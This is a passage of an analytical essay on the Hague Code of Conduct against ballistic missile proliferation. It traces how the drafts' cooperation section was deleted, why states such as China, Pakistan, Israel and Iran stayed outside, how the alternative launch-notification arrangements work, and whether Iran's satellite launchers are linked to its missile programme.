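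Accounts differ about when "incentives" became "cooperation". Van Diepen places the change at the Paris meeting of February 2002, and Wagner's news report on that meeting, *States Meet to Discuss Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct*, still quotes the Helsinki wording. The drafts suggest that the change came earlier, in the Ottawa version. Smith, writing soon after the Paris meeting, found the new terms in that version and said it was the one submitted in Paris. Wagner notes that the organisers did not publish the text when the meeting ended, so he may have relied on the older draft, which was already in print.

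Ahlström reports that France then removed the whole section before the Madrid meeting in June. Harris (2002) missed this change and, a month after Madrid, still described the cooperative measures in *International code of conduct against ballistic missile proliferation* much as they stood in the Ottawa draft.

A line in the adopted Code's preamble recognises that states which join "may wish to consider" cooperating with one another "to this end", referring to the preceding paragraph on the strengthening of security arrangements and non-proliferation. The line does not mention space, or states that give anything up. Smith (2002), in *Stuck on the Launch Pad?*, called it "so insipid that there seems little point in retaining it at all".

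| Text | What other states would do | What the recipient would give up |
|---|---|---|
| GCS proposals, 1999–2001 | Help with peaceful space programmes and provide security assurances | Missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction |
| Helsinki draft, October 2000 | Consider providing incentives | Missile "and/or" launcher programmes, present and future |
| Ottawa draft, September 2001 | Consider cooperative measures, on request | The same |
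| French revision, before June 2002 | No section on cooperation | No such condition |
| Hague Code, November 2002 | Perhaps "wish to consider" cooperative measures | Nothing |

### A launch in exchange for a launcher

The words "and/or" could have made a great difference to a country with a space programme. On a lenient reading, it could qualify for help by closing only its missile programme, while a strict reading required it to give up its space launcher too. The phrase "as appropriate" did not settle which reading applied, and because all help was voluntary, a supplier could insist on the strict one.

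Even the lenient reading did not help a country that had a launcher but no missiles. Brazil had renounced military ballistic missiles in 1995, so it could have qualified only by eliminating its satellite launcher. The same draft said that all countries must be able to "reap the benefits" of space for peaceful purposes, so a government could reasonably ask why it might be rewarded for scrapping a civilian rocket.

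The drafters did have a technical reason for offering to launch a state's satellites. A state that closed its missile programme but kept its launcher would have kept much of what it needed to start again, and the Code had no inspectors to find out if it did. The offer avoided this problem by letting the state use space without its own rocket.

Ahlström gives "subsidized launch services" as his example of the cooperation the draft had in mind. *On Thin Ice*, Smith's article from the summer of 2002, describes one way to organise it. A consortium of countries with launchers would launch satellites at favourable rates for states that agreed not to develop launchers of their own. Smith credits the idea to Lawrence Scheinman, who had advocated it since at least 1995. Smith thought such ventures were becoming more attractive to the launching countries too, because demand for launches was shrinking.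 To show that cooperation was practical, he pointed out that Russia had just launched an American telecommunications satellite from Kazakhstan.

A consortium would have been fairly safe for non-proliferation, because the customer would hand over a satellite and never have to handle the engines or the guidance system. Speier had warned about what China might learn from its American customers when it launched their satellites, but in a consortium the launching countries would already know how to build the rocket.

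The offer was less impressive as compensation, because a state that accepted would depend on foreign suppliers for every satellite and would lose the engineers and factories that a launcher programme supports. At the Code's launch in The Hague, Britain said that the Code posed no threat to genuine civilian launcher programmes. Smith commented that the real issue was access to technology, not access to space.

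Argentina's experience supports him. It had given up ballistic missiles and joined the MTCR, but Smith says export controls still blocked its access to launcher technology. Its delegate told the conference that a state's "general behaviour" should count when others decided whether to cooperate with it. Discounted launches would not have resolved Argentina's complaint about access to technology.

Smith also mentioned an arrangement that would have let states keep their launchers. Under it, a state that accepted stronger verification would gradually get more access to restricted technology. This comes closer to what Argentina was asking for. But it would have required the inspections the drafters had avoided and some relaxation of the export controls they had set out to protect.

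North Korea came closest to giving up missiles in exchange for satellite launches. According to Abrosimov, it offered in July 2000 to stop developing and testing long-range missiles that could put satellites into orbit, if others would launch two or three satellites a year for it free of charge. Pikayev writes that late that year North Korea and the United States were discussing a somewhat different deal, in which North Korea would freeze its missile programme in exchange for three launches from a foreign site. They did not reach an agreement, and by the summer of 2002 the talks had not resumed under President Bush.

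We can't tell whether North Korea would have kept such a bargain, but its offer shows that a government with a serious missile programme was prepared to ask for launches in return. American opposition to incentives also looks less absolute, since the Clinton administration was discussing launches for North Korea while rejecting Russia's general scheme.

### Why the section went

Ahlström says the section was dropped because non-members found it vague and found the notion of "buying out" missile programmes contentious, since launchers have civilian uses. The drafters could have answered the first complaint by promising something definite. Some delegations in Paris asked for a firmer commitment to cooperation in return for forgoing missiles and launchers, and Smith cites a newspaper report from October 2001 that Iran, India and Pakistan were disappointed to find nothing more concrete in the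 text. Deleting the section could satisfy only those who objected to the idea of a buy-out.

The Arms Control Association's *States Hold Second Missile Code of Conduct Meeting* says that France incorporated the suggestions from Paris into its next draft. The suggestions on cooperation conflicted, so France could not have written a stronger section on it that pleased everyone. Wagner reports that some participants wanted more incentives, but that there were also questions about whether MTCR members should offer launcher technology to states that joined.

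Van Diepen says the drafters feared that a government might use its membership to get help building missiles, as well as to claim that the Code had approved them. He says they therefore played down incentives and made the language more general. He was in a good position to know, but he was writing twenty years later. Smith's article on the launch, which he cites at that point, reports the cut without giving this reason.

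The fear makes most sense if a state could qualify by giving up its missiles while keeping its launcher programme, because technical help with launchers could later be useful for missiles. A state that gave up both and received only launches would have no rocket programme left to assist or legitimise. The drafters could have removed much of the risk by specifying which kind of help they meant, although they would still have needed a way to check that the programmes had ended.

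Harris offers a third explanation, that Washington did not favour "trading missiles for rockets" because the technology was almost identical. He cites Speier, a former Pentagon official, who compared the exchange to "offering peaceful nuclear explosions" to countries that refrained from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison works well against helping a country build launchers, since a launcher could be used as a missile just as a nuclear device for digging a canal could be used as a bomb.

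Speier's comparison works less well against launch services. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised its non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions but did not let them have the explosive devices. A launch consortium would have followed the same principle, with the suppliers keeping the rockets. The comparison therefore gives no reason to reject subsidised launches, the mildest form of the offer.

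American opposition probably limited how far other states could strengthen the section. Any amendment needed consensus, and Smith reports that the United States flatly refused to accept substantial changes to the Code. But as a member of the MTCR, it had gone along with the weak versions agreed at Helsinki and Ottawa. American opposition is therefore a better explanation for why nobody strengthened the section than for why France removed it.

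The most likely sequence combines all of these explanations. The MTCR's members wrote a weak section because they did not want to reward or assist missile programmes. Non-members then criticised it, some for promising too little and others for proposing to buy out programmes with civilian uses. France could not strengthen the offer without American consent, and deletion was the change that nobody blocked. That last step is an inference, because none of these accounts comes from the French officials who revised the draft. Non-members had also commented on the Helsinki text before the Ottawa meeting, so some of the earlier changes may have come from them.

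### What the cut cost

Smith thought the deletion was a mistake. In his view, the only significant change from the Paris and Madrid meetings made the Code "less, not more, attractive" to the states the meetings were meant to engage. He doubted that the sentence in the preamble could attract any government that saw launcher cooperation as a test of whether an agreement was fair. Ireland, speaking at the Code's launch, also supported technical cooperation as a way to draw in the absent states.

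He is right about the direction of the change, but the section had offered little even before it. Under the Ottawa draft, a state that dismantled its rockets could ask for help, and every other state could refuse. A government is unlikely to have closed a missile programme on those terms, or joined the Code because of them. The more serious loss was the chance to turn the section into a real offer, though the consensus rule had already made that unlikely.

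The deletion also left states free to make their own bargains. Van Diepen records that South Africa had eliminated the key parts of what it called a space launcher programme by 1995, and that several former Warsaw Pact countries got rid of Soviet-made missiles, mostly in cooperation with the United States. They did so without help from the Code. Harris expected Central and Eastern European countries to keep scrapping such weapons because they wanted to join NATO and the EU. He also thought European governments were well placed to offer incentives to reformers in Iran.

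Smith himself also makes a case for having kept the Code modest, accepting its underlying philosophy "that the best first step is one that the most can make". Most of the 93 states that subscribed in 2002 had no long-range rocket to give up, so they lost nothing when the section was dropped. Under a stronger section, suppliers would have been asked to pay for launches or share technology, and some might have refused to join.

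The failure of Russia's plan fits this argument. Pikayev, who was broadly sympathetic to the GCS, thought its breadth was the major obstacle to agreeing on anything specific. Fedorov considered its security guarantees impractical because protecting a state that had halted its missile programme was probably neither politically nor militarily feasible. But the United States boycotted the Russian meetings and supported the Code, and that alone may have decided which of them survived, so comparing the two is not a clean test of whether modest plans do better than ambitious ones.

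While the Code was under discussion, Russian delegates kept asking for "more detailed wordings" on technological cooperation and on guarantees for countries that gave up their missiles, according to Harris. Spain was interested in a promise not to use ballistic missiles against such countries. Neither proposal reached the final text.

Deleting the cooperation section also removed the draft's only provision for a country giving up its launchers, a prospect objectionable to states with space programmes. The adopted Code does not ask any country to give up its launchers. But France kept the vigilance clause, which had appeared in nearly the same words in the Helsinki draft, alongside the offer of incentives.

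## Why did China, Pakistan and other states stay outside?

Of the governments whose reasons Ahlström recorded in 2002, only India and Brazil objected mainly to the Code's treatment of space launchers. China and Israel both had rockets that could reach orbit, but they objected instead to the Code's transparency measures. Pakistan objected to the omission of cruise missiles. Smith adds that Egypt objected to how the text was produced.

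Governments seldom give all their reasons in public, so analysts have suggested others. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021), a paper from a French research foundation, gives the fullest account for China. The European Union, which promotes the Code, paid for the paper, and its authors want China to join. The table shows only what the four governments said.

| State | Stated reason | Source | Own orbital launcher | Space in the stated case |
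|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Could not accept the transparency and confidence-building measures; later cited unnamed "concerns" | Ahlström, for 2002; Bondaz and colleagues, for 2004 | Yes | Absent |
| Pakistan | The Code left out cruise missiles, and the meetings ignored Pakistan's concerns | Ahlström and Smith, for 2002 | No | Secondary |
| Israel | The Code would harm its security and did not suit the Middle East | Ahlström, for November 2002 | Yes | Absent |
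| Egypt | The drafting was not properly multilateral | Smith, for October 2002 | No | Absent |

### Objections to openness

China objected while the draft was still under discussion. According to Smith, it wanted the confidence-building measures to be voluntary, so that each state could choose which ones to apply. The final text did not allow this, which Ahlström gives as the reason China refused to join.

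China's later statements were vaguer. In October 2004, when the UN first debated a resolution on the Code, China said it agreed with the Code's aim but had not joined because "some of China's concerns had not been solved", without naming them. In a short 2011 statement, China described its policy as "in line with the principle and purposes" of the Code but gave no reason for staying out. Bondaz and colleagues found no other official Chinese statement on the Code between 2002 and 2021. The concerns could have included space launchers, but India had already publicly objected on those grounds, and China could easily have done the same.

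Israel objected more directly, saying that the Code would "harm its national security" and was "not suitable for the political reality in the Middle East". In a reply to the UN the same year, it accepted that confidence-building measures could be useful for missiles, but said they should begin within a region. The Code has one set of measures for everyone and no way to adapt them to a particular region.

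Japan also had doubts about applying such measures everywhere and told the UN that some could damage regional security, but it still subscribed. Japan helped write the text as a founding member of the MTCR, and Smith says it was among the states that insisted on the clause stating that membership does not justify a missile programme. Israel had no comparable say over the draft. Its objection was also harder to meet, because any notice of an Israeli test sent to the other subscribers would have reached some of its neighbours.

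### Cruise missiles and the drafting process

The Code's omission of cruise missiles was a gap, and some delegations had raised it in Paris. Pakistan may also have had India in mind. India had begun flight tests of BrahMos, a cruise missile it was developing with Russia, in 2001, and Pakistan did not test its own cruise missile until 2005. A code limited to ballistic missiles would have required Pakistan to report its main long-range weapons but would not have required India to report BrahMos.

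In October 2002 Egypt told the UN that it had taken part in the meetings "in good faith", but that the efforts "always fell short of the necessary requirements of a multilateral exercise". A month later Pakistan said that the short series of meetings had not taken its concerns into account. The way the MTCR's members ran the process supports both complaints, and Smith says that even the status of the meetings was often unclear.

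Critics of the process wanted the UN to handle missiles instead, but the UN's effort was going badly. A panel of government experts, including members from Iran, India, Pakistan and the United States, reported in July 2002. South Africa said afterwards that the panel "could not agree on a single recommendation". In November the General Assembly voted 104 to 3, with 60 abstentions, to continue the work. Israel and the United States were among the three opponents, and the EU's members abstained.

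A government could therefore ask for a UN process because it wanted a fairer agreement, or because it expected the UN to produce none. Egypt's statement fits either motive. Egypt had attended both of the Code's main meetings, which suggests some interest in the result. But Israel, whose objection had nothing to do with procedure, also stayed out.

Of the four, only Pakistan also raised the issue of space. At the UN in the autumn of 2002, it spoke in favour of the peaceful use of space technology, as did Brazil, India and South Africa. South Africa complained that early drafts of the Code had not dealt adequately with the subject, but it still subscribed. Such statements are therefore weak evidence that concerns about space kept a country out.

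Pakistan had some reason to care about the launcher clauses. It had no orbital launcher, and to build one it would probably have needed the kind of foreign help that the vigilance clause discourages. Smith treats access to launcher technology as part of a wider grievance over export controls and nuclear disarmament. He thinks this grievance and the Code's origin in the MTCR kept both India and Pakistan from joining.

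Pakistan may have had another worry that it left out of its public reasons. In August 2002 an EU official said that one country, which the official did not name, feared the Code would force it to abide by other agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Smith thought that if the country was not India, it was almost certainly Pakistan, which had voiced similar concerns. Neither country had joined the treaty, and both had tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

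### What analysts infer about China

Bondaz and colleagues attribute China's absence mainly to secrecy. China is fairly open about when it would use nuclear weapons, but has never published an estimate of how many warheads or missiles it has. It kept a much smaller nuclear force than the United States or Russia, and such a force is more likely to survive an attack if the enemy doesn't know how many missiles China has or where they are.

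The annual declaration would threaten this secrecy only slightly. The French researchers suggest that China may fear pressure to reveal the size of its force or the location of its bases. But they concede that the Code does not specify how detailed a declaration must be, and that subscribing states interpret the duty very differently. China could submit a page of general policy, much of it taken from defence papers it already publishes.

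Launch notices and yearly counts would reveal more. American officials estimated that China tested up to 100 ballistic missiles in 2019 and 220 in 2020, and China announced very few of them. At the 2020 rate, it would have had to send more than four notices a week. Bondaz and colleagues report from their interviews a general feeling in China that notices would give foreign powers more time to prepare to collect intelligence on its tests. This is the most credible of the inferred reasons because it is close to what China itself said in 2002.

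The researchers also think China wants to avoid limits on its growing missile force, and that this conflicts with the Code's call for restraint. In 2019 China rejected joining a version of the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union had given up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Joining would have required China to destroy many of its most useful missiles, whereas the Code requires it to destroy none. China could also have subscribed to the Code with a reservation about the restraint clause, as John Bolton did for the United States.

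Another possible explanation, closer to the peaceful-use objection, is China's experience with the MTCR. China applied to join in 2004, but existing members, above all the United States, objected to its missile exports and weak export controls. According to Bondaz and colleagues, China now sees the MTCR as a cartel of industrialised countries, and worries that the Code could become similar and tighten control over transfers of missile technology. They add that Brazil and Indonesia see the Code itself as a cartel that denies launch technology to emerging countries. The researchers base this comparison on an interview, and found no statement in which a Chinese official makes the argument about the Code.

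China's position is quite different from that of a country trying to build its first launcher. It carried out 39 space launches in 2020, against 44 by the United States and 17 by Russia. It does not need foreign help to reach orbit, so the vigilance clause would affect it mainly as a supplier. Bondaz and colleagues describe substantial allegations, with supporting evidence, that China has sent missiles or missile technology to Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and they count these exports among the reasons for its absence. If they are right, China has stayed outside at least as much to protect its freedom to export missiles and missile technology as to defend the right to explore space.

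Chinese experts have written very little about the Code. The national academic database did not list the term when the French researchers searched it. In 2013 two scholars in Shanghai called the Code useless because it was not legally binding and important countries such as Brazil and India had not joined. A Chinese paper from 2021 described the Code's limited scope as a weakness. None of these complaints is about launchers, but there are too few publications to infer much about what Chinese officials think in private.

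### Missile states without launchers

The Middle East offers a rough check on how much the space objection explains. *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group, 2025) lists ten states in the region that have ballistic missiles. Only Qatar and Turkey have subscribed to the Code. Of the other eight, Iran and Israel have their own orbital launchers, while Bahrain, Egypt, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates do not.

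Those six states have no launcher programme that the Code could restrict. Some may hope to build a launcher one day, and a government can object on principle to a rule that does not yet affect it. But all eight absent states keep missiles in a region where missiles are often used. The report cites an estimate that the Middle East accounted for 90 per cent of all ballistic missiles fired in combat between 1945 and 2017.

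The Youth Group sets out the security case for staying outside the Code, which is that a subscribing state would have to be open about its missiles while its rivals and missile-armed groups kept theirs hidden. The group replies that the Code requires so little that a state would lose almost nothing by subscribing before its rivals. It notes that Iraq, Jordan, Qatar and Turkey face the same regional dangers and have subscribed. The comparison is less persuasive for Israel, which has a nuclear missile force to conceal, than for a state with a few short-range missiles.

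The region's states have also been slow to accept the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those treaties do not restrict space launchers, so the peaceful-use objection can't explain the wider pattern. That objection may still matter to Iran, which is a separate case.

### How the absent states vote at the UN

A government can vote for the General Assembly's resolutions on the Code without having to subscribe to it. China voted in favour in 2004, 2005 and 2008, then abstained on all six resolutions from 2010 to 2020. In 2020, 176 states voted in favour, and Pakistan and Syria were among the ten that abstained with China.

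China's early votes were consistent with its statement that it supported the Code's aim but not all of its contents. The change in its votes in 2010 is harder to explain. Bondaz and colleagues say that Chinese leaders have never justified their votes on these resolutions. Resentment at the MTCR's refusal in 2004 may have played a part, but China went on supporting the Code at the UN for several years afterwards.

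Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) records the 2024 votes on the resolution. The First Committee, where the General Assembly discusses disarmament, passed it by 167 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly then passed it by 172 to 2, with 10 abstentions. Iran, Indonesia and Brazil explained their votes in the Committee, and Russia, the European Union and Austria did so in the Assembly.

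China, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt explained their votes on other resolutions that autumn, but not on this one. Three countries did speak in the Committee, including Brazil and Indonesia, the two that Bondaz and colleagues name as seeing the Code as a cartel over launch technology.

China argues for peaceful uses at the UN in a separate resolution of its own on international cooperation. The General Assembly passed it in 2024 by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions, a much narrower margin than for the resolution on the Code. Pakistan and Cuba also made statements on it. The Assembly passed the Chinese resolution again in December 2026, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Korean-language report from Chinese state media. China's foreign ministry said at the time that building barriers in science and technology went against the popular will.

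China has openly claimed a right to technology for peaceful ends when objecting to technology barriers in general, but it did not make that claim in either of its two known statements on the Code. The launcher clauses are therefore less likely to have been its main reason for staying outside, though it may dislike them too.

Pakistan also promotes confidence-building, provided it is regional. Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* reports that the First Committee adopted a Pakistani resolution on regional and subregional confidence-building measures without a vote in November 2026. Pakistan's UN mission said it had led such initiatives "for decades".

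### Launch notices by other routes

Pakistan and China both give notice of some launches without belonging to the Code. India and Pakistan were already doing so in 2002, and Smith concluded that the Code's measures had not kept them away. In 2005 India and Pakistan signed an agreement that requires each to warn the other of ballistic missile flight tests at least three days before the planned test period.

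Pakistan's 2005 agreement with India weakens its objection that the Code does not cover cruise missiles, because the agreement does not cover them either. Pakistan accepted the omission when India had to give the same warnings in return. It may have thought a partial agreement was worth having with its main rival but not with a hundred distant countries.

China and Russia have had a notification agreement since 2010, which they renewed in 2020 for ten years. Bondaz and colleagues call it the least ambitious existing agreement of its kind. Each side reports only missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and only when it fires them towards the other. Either may withhold notice in "exceptional cases". The agreement presumably does not cover most Chinese missile tests.

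| | Hague Code | China–Russia | India–Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | All subscribing states | The other country | The other country |
| Missiles covered | Ballistic missiles, without a definition | Range over 2,000 km, fired towards the other country | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles |
| Space launchers covered | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum notice | None | 24 hours | Three days |

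China's agreement with Russia provides for notification of "launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles", pairing the two much as the Code does. China was thus willing to report both kinds of rocket under one arrangement, so the pairing alone can't have been a decisive objection. But the agreement covers only notification, so a government could accept it and still dislike the Code's vigilance clause, which concerns helping other countries build launchers.

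China also gives notice case by case. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific after telling the United States and some other governments in advance. It gave notice again before testing a submarine-launched missile in July 2026, but the US State Department complained that the message was late and gave too little detail, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. This practice lets China choose whether to give notice of each test, whom to tell and how much to say.

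The obstacle for China seems to be the standing duty to notify every subscribing state of every launch. Warning Russia about a missile flying in its direction reduces the risk that Russia will mistake a test for an attack, but announcing a short-range test deep inside China does little to reduce that risk and lets American intelligence know when to watch. Pakistan has less reason to object to notification itself, since it already warns India, the country most likely to misread a Pakistani launch.

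In 2002 North Korea, a state outside the Code, promised much more than notification when it agreed with Japan to extend its halt on missile tests indefinitely. Within weeks it threatened to resume testing unless Japan met its demands for economic aid. A state can use a promise to one country as leverage in this way more easily than a promise to a hundred. North Korea had declined to attend the meetings in Paris and Madrid, and Smith reports no stated reason for its refusal to join the Code.

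Israel's objection may be more fundamental than Egypt's, because Israel did not want this kind of openness at all until the region's politics changed. Egypt objected to the procedure, so it might have accepted the launch notices in a text drafted at the UN.

In August 2026, 41 countries called for advance notice of long-range missile tests and space launches to "affected states". They mentioned the Code as one possible way to provide it, without insisting that China join. Meeting this request outside the Code would let China leave out its short-range tests and avoid the annual declaration. But it would still have to give 24 hours' warning to some of the governments that it suspects of using the time to gather intelligence.

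## Does Iran's space programme show that the Code's suspicion is justified?

Iran's space programme does more to support the drafters' suspicion of launchers than that of any other state outside the Code. One of its two families of satellite launcher could lead to a missile with a much longer range than any Iran admits to wanting. The other looks less like a weapon than critics have claimed. When explaining its opposition to the Code, however, Iran has focused on who wrote the text and said little about launchers.

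### Twenty-five years of the same complaint

A resolution that Iran sponsored in 2000 led to a UN study of the missile issue "in all its aspects". Smith records that most of the Non-Aligned Movement supported the proposal. Almost all the MTCR's members abstained, although they later held many of the seats in the study group. According to Harris, the United States, France and other MTCR members sidelined the study in favour of the Code.

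Iran still took an active part in the Paris meeting on the draft Code in February 2002. Shortly before it, an Iranian official, Hamid Eslami-Zad, said that the world's countries needed to discuss missiles professionally under UN supervision. In June, Iran pulled out of the Madrid meeting at the last minute.

Iran made its fullest known statement on the Code in October 2004, when Chile brought a resolution welcoming the Code to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 17th meeting* (2004), shows that the meeting was ill-tempered. Iran proposed three amendments on behalf of itself, Egypt, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. The first widened a phrase about combating the proliferation of weapons to cover their development as well. The second called the Code a "first" practical step, a word Iran said came from the Code itself. The third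 asked the United Nations to explore what should come next.

Chile replied that the 114 sponsors had decided the text was "not open for amendment". The committee rejected each amendment by more than 100 votes, with 17 to 23 in favour. Russia, a subscribing state, voted for two of them. The resolution then passed by 137 votes to 2, with Iran and Egypt against.

Iran told the committee that the sponsors had drafted the resolution "behind closed doors" and offered it on a "take-it-or-leave-it basis". Other delegations' behaviour that day gives the complaint some support. Oman had intended to vote in favour but refused to take part because of how the sponsors had acted. Sudan, which had subscribed to the Code, said it would have preferred a short delay.

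Iran did not mention space in its speeches or amendments. In the same debate, Cuba, Mexico and Egypt complained that the Code neglected peaceful technology or cooperation, although Egypt's objection in 2002 had been about procedure. Iran did not join them, but it may have shared their objection, since a newspaper reported in 2001 that Iran was disappointed by the draft's weak incentives. On this evidence, however, space was not its main public reason for opposing the Code.

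That same afternoon the committee passed Iran's own resolution on missiles by 98 votes to 2, with 60 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General for a report and then for a third panel of government experts, to meet in 2007 and 2008. The EU doubted that a panel with an unchanged mandate would do better than the first, which had agreed on no recommendations, or the second, which had failed to agree on a report. The third panel agreed on a report in 2008, but it led to no limits on missiles.

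Iran's position has hardly changed since. In 2014 it cast the only vote against that year's resolution on the Code in the UN committee, where 152 states voted in favour. Iran's draft decision *Missiles* kept the country's own agenda item before the committee in 2024. In October 2025 the Iranian diplomat Hassan Rahimi Majd told the committee that disarmament needed "transparent, inclusive, and consensus-based processes" within the UN (*Statement by Mr. Hassan Rahimi Majd*, 2025).

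A government can hold such a view for a quarter of a century out of conviction, or because negotiating by consensus gives it a veto. Iran belongs to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which were negotiated in the multilateral forum in Geneva, and in 2025 it again declared firm support for both, which is some evidence that it is sincere. But those treaties ban weapons that Iran says it doesn't want, while a missile agreement would affect weapons its defence depends on.

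### The launchers and who runs them

Iran's space programme grew out of its missile programme. According to the JISS, an Israeli security institute, officials were already calling for a satellite launcher based on the Shahab-3 when Iran first tested that missile in July 1998. The resulting launcher, the Safir, put Iran's first domestically launched satellite into orbit in February 2009, and the larger Simorgh followed. Both carry satellites for the Iranian Space Agency, which is under the communications ministry.

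Iran's space agency does not build its own rockets. Nadimi, an analyst at the Washington Institute, traces the work to the space group of the Defence Ministry's Aerospace Industries Organization, which also develops and makes most of Iran's missiles. Iranian officials don't hide the ministry's role. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran's new Pars-2 satellite ready to launch*, the head of the space agency, Hassan Salarieh, mentions in passing that "colleagues in the defence ministry" are working on the Simorgh rocket.

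A second programme became public on 22 April 2020, when the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) launched a military satellite called Noor on a new rocket, the Qased. The IRGC is a military force separate from the regular army, and its aerospace branch runs Iran's missile force. The IRGC has since added another rocket, the Qaem-100.

| Launcher | Run by | Propellant | First satellite in orbit | Link with missiles |
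|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safir | Defence Ministry, for the space agency | Liquid | February 2009 | First stage from the Shahab-3 family |
| Simorgh | Defence Ministry, for the space agency | Liquid | January 2024 | First stage uses a cluster of Shahab-3-type engines |
| Qased | IRGC | Liquid first stage, solid fuel above | April 2020 | First stage from the Shahab-3 family |
| Qaem-100 | IRGC | Solid | January 2024 | Large solid-fuel motors, which suit a long-range missile |

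The civilian launchers have had a poor record. In February 2020 a Simorgh failed to put a satellite called Zafar into orbit, and The National reported that Iran had by then failed four times in a row to reach orbit. The Simorgh did not succeed for almost four more years. The Qased reached orbit on its first known attempt, two months after the Zafar failure.

### Two readings of the same rockets

On the innocent reading, Iran has a civilian space programme that happens to produce skills its missile engineers can use. The satellites have plausible civilian uses. According to Tehran Times' *Iran building 35 new satellites as space program accelerates*, Salarieh said that more than 35 were under construction and listed uses such as finding the sources of dust storms, measuring mountain snow and prospecting for minerals. He also said that 170 to 180 private companies in Iran were working with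 satellite data. This is good evidence that Iran wants satellites, but weaker evidence about why it builds launchers, because a country can use satellites launched by others.

The engineering of the civilian rockets is better evidence. When the Qased first flew, Hinz (2020) judged in *Have Iran's Space Ambitions Taken a Worrisome New Turn?* that fears that earlier Iranian space launches were cover for an intercontinental missile had been "vastly overblown". According to the European Leadership Network, which first published his analysis, the Simorgh relies on fairly old liquid-fuel technology. In theory Iran could base an intercontinental missile on it, but the weapon would be too large and too immobile to be of much use. Iran would have to fuel it in the open, at a site its enemies had photographed many times.

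The case for suspicion starts with the factories that Iran's space and missile programmes share. JISS's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Goes to Space* calls the "civilian" programme "nothing but an integral component of the military missile effort". Sheldon (IISS, 2024) thinks launcher and missile development have separated in most countries, but names Iran and Israel as states that have pursued longer-range missiles "under the guise" of building launchers.

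A shared factory and engine don't settle whether the suspicion is justified, since the JISS itself points out that the early space powers also adapted their missiles. A suspicious observer needs to find features of the launchers that make more sense for a weapon than for launching a satellite, and the IRGC's rockets have several.

Solid fuel is the most important of them. Hinz saw "strong indications" that the IRGC was hedging, that is, acquiring the technology for long-range missiles without yet deciding to build them. According to the European Leadership Network's analysis, a large solid-fuel launcher, unlike the Simorgh, could become a workable intercontinental missile "with relative ease". The Soufan Center, an American security research group, notes that such rockets also give less warning. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin told JNS, a news agency, that crews erect and fire the Qased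 like a ballistic missile, without a launch tower. A satellite agency gains little from this, because it seldom needs to launch without warning.

The IRGC's plans suggest the same conclusion. Iran Watch's *How the Ghaem-100 Rocket Puts Iran’s Space Program on a New Trajectory* reports that the head of the IRGC's space command named the Qaem-105, 110 and 120 as the next steps. Iran Watch found no public evidence that the IRGC could build liquid-fuel launchers. The civilian agency, by contrast, plans to move to super-cold liquid propellants, which are poorly suited to weapons. If both programmes keep to their plans, their rockets will become less alike.

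Iran's stated limit on missile range gives it a reason to hedge by launching satellites. It has said that it limits its missiles to 2,000 kilometres, although a delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Iran had tested one able to fly 2,500 (United Nations, 2017). Under the formula for burnout speed given earlier, a 2,000-kilometre missile needs to reach only about 4.1 kilometres per second, a little over half the speed of a satellite in low orbit. As long as Iran keeps to its limit, satellite launches are the only respectable way for its engineers to practise separating three stages and steering the last one at speeds that no missile within the limit would reach.

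The first Qased was still some way from being a weapon. According to the European Leadership Network's analysis, it was too weak to carry any reasonable payload to intercontinental range, though as a missile it would have exceeded 2,000 kilometres. Tal Inbar, an Israeli space expert, told JNS that the IRGC's launchers would not "immediately" produce missiles with warheads, but that this was not very far away. Mike Elleman of the IISS told The National that Iran could turn its launchers into missiles within five to ten years if the IRGC's programme continued. The earliest date in that forecast has passed, but in 2025 the Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group still gave 2,000 kilometres as the distance at which Iran's missiles could strike accurately and reliably. The satellite launches also have not tested a warhead's re-entry.

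The evidence supports Hinz's division better than either sweeping view. The Simorgh is a satellite launcher derived from missile technology, while the IRGC's solid-fuel line makes good sense as a hedge. This justifies the Code's vigilance clause in Iran's case, because a foreign engineer who helped with the Qaem-100's motors would be helping the people who run Iran's missile force.

Iran's space programme gives weaker support to the principle that launcher programmes "should not be used to conceal" missile programmes. Iran parades its missiles, and it displayed the Shahab-3 a decade before a launcher derived from it reached orbit. The IRGC announced its first satellite as a military one and released pictures of the control centre. The worry is that Iran might later build a missile using skills it has acquired openly.

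Pre-launch notices would not have helped much with that worry either. Iran could have truthfully announced that a "space launch vehicle" would leave Shahroud, the IRGC's launch site in northern Iran, on a certain day. Analysts instead learned about the Qased's solid fuel and the lack of a launch tower from pictures that Iran chose to publish.

### What the Security Council required

Iran never subscribed to the Code, which would not have prohibited its launches anyway. The legally binding limits came from the UN Security Council, which can bind every UN member. In June 2010 the Council adopted resolution 1929 in response to Iran's nuclear programme. Five years later it adopted resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, known as the JCPOA, and replaced the earlier resolutions. The two resolutions have similar passages on missiles, but small differences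 in wording made a large difference to space launches.

| | Resolution 1929 (2010) | Resolution 2231 (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Iran "shall not undertake" the activity | Iran "is called upon not to undertake" it |
| Missiles covered | Those "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | Those "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons" |
| Launches covered | Those "using ballistic missile technology" | Those "using such ballistic missile technology" |
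| Duration | Until the Council lifted it | Eight years at most, to October 2023 |

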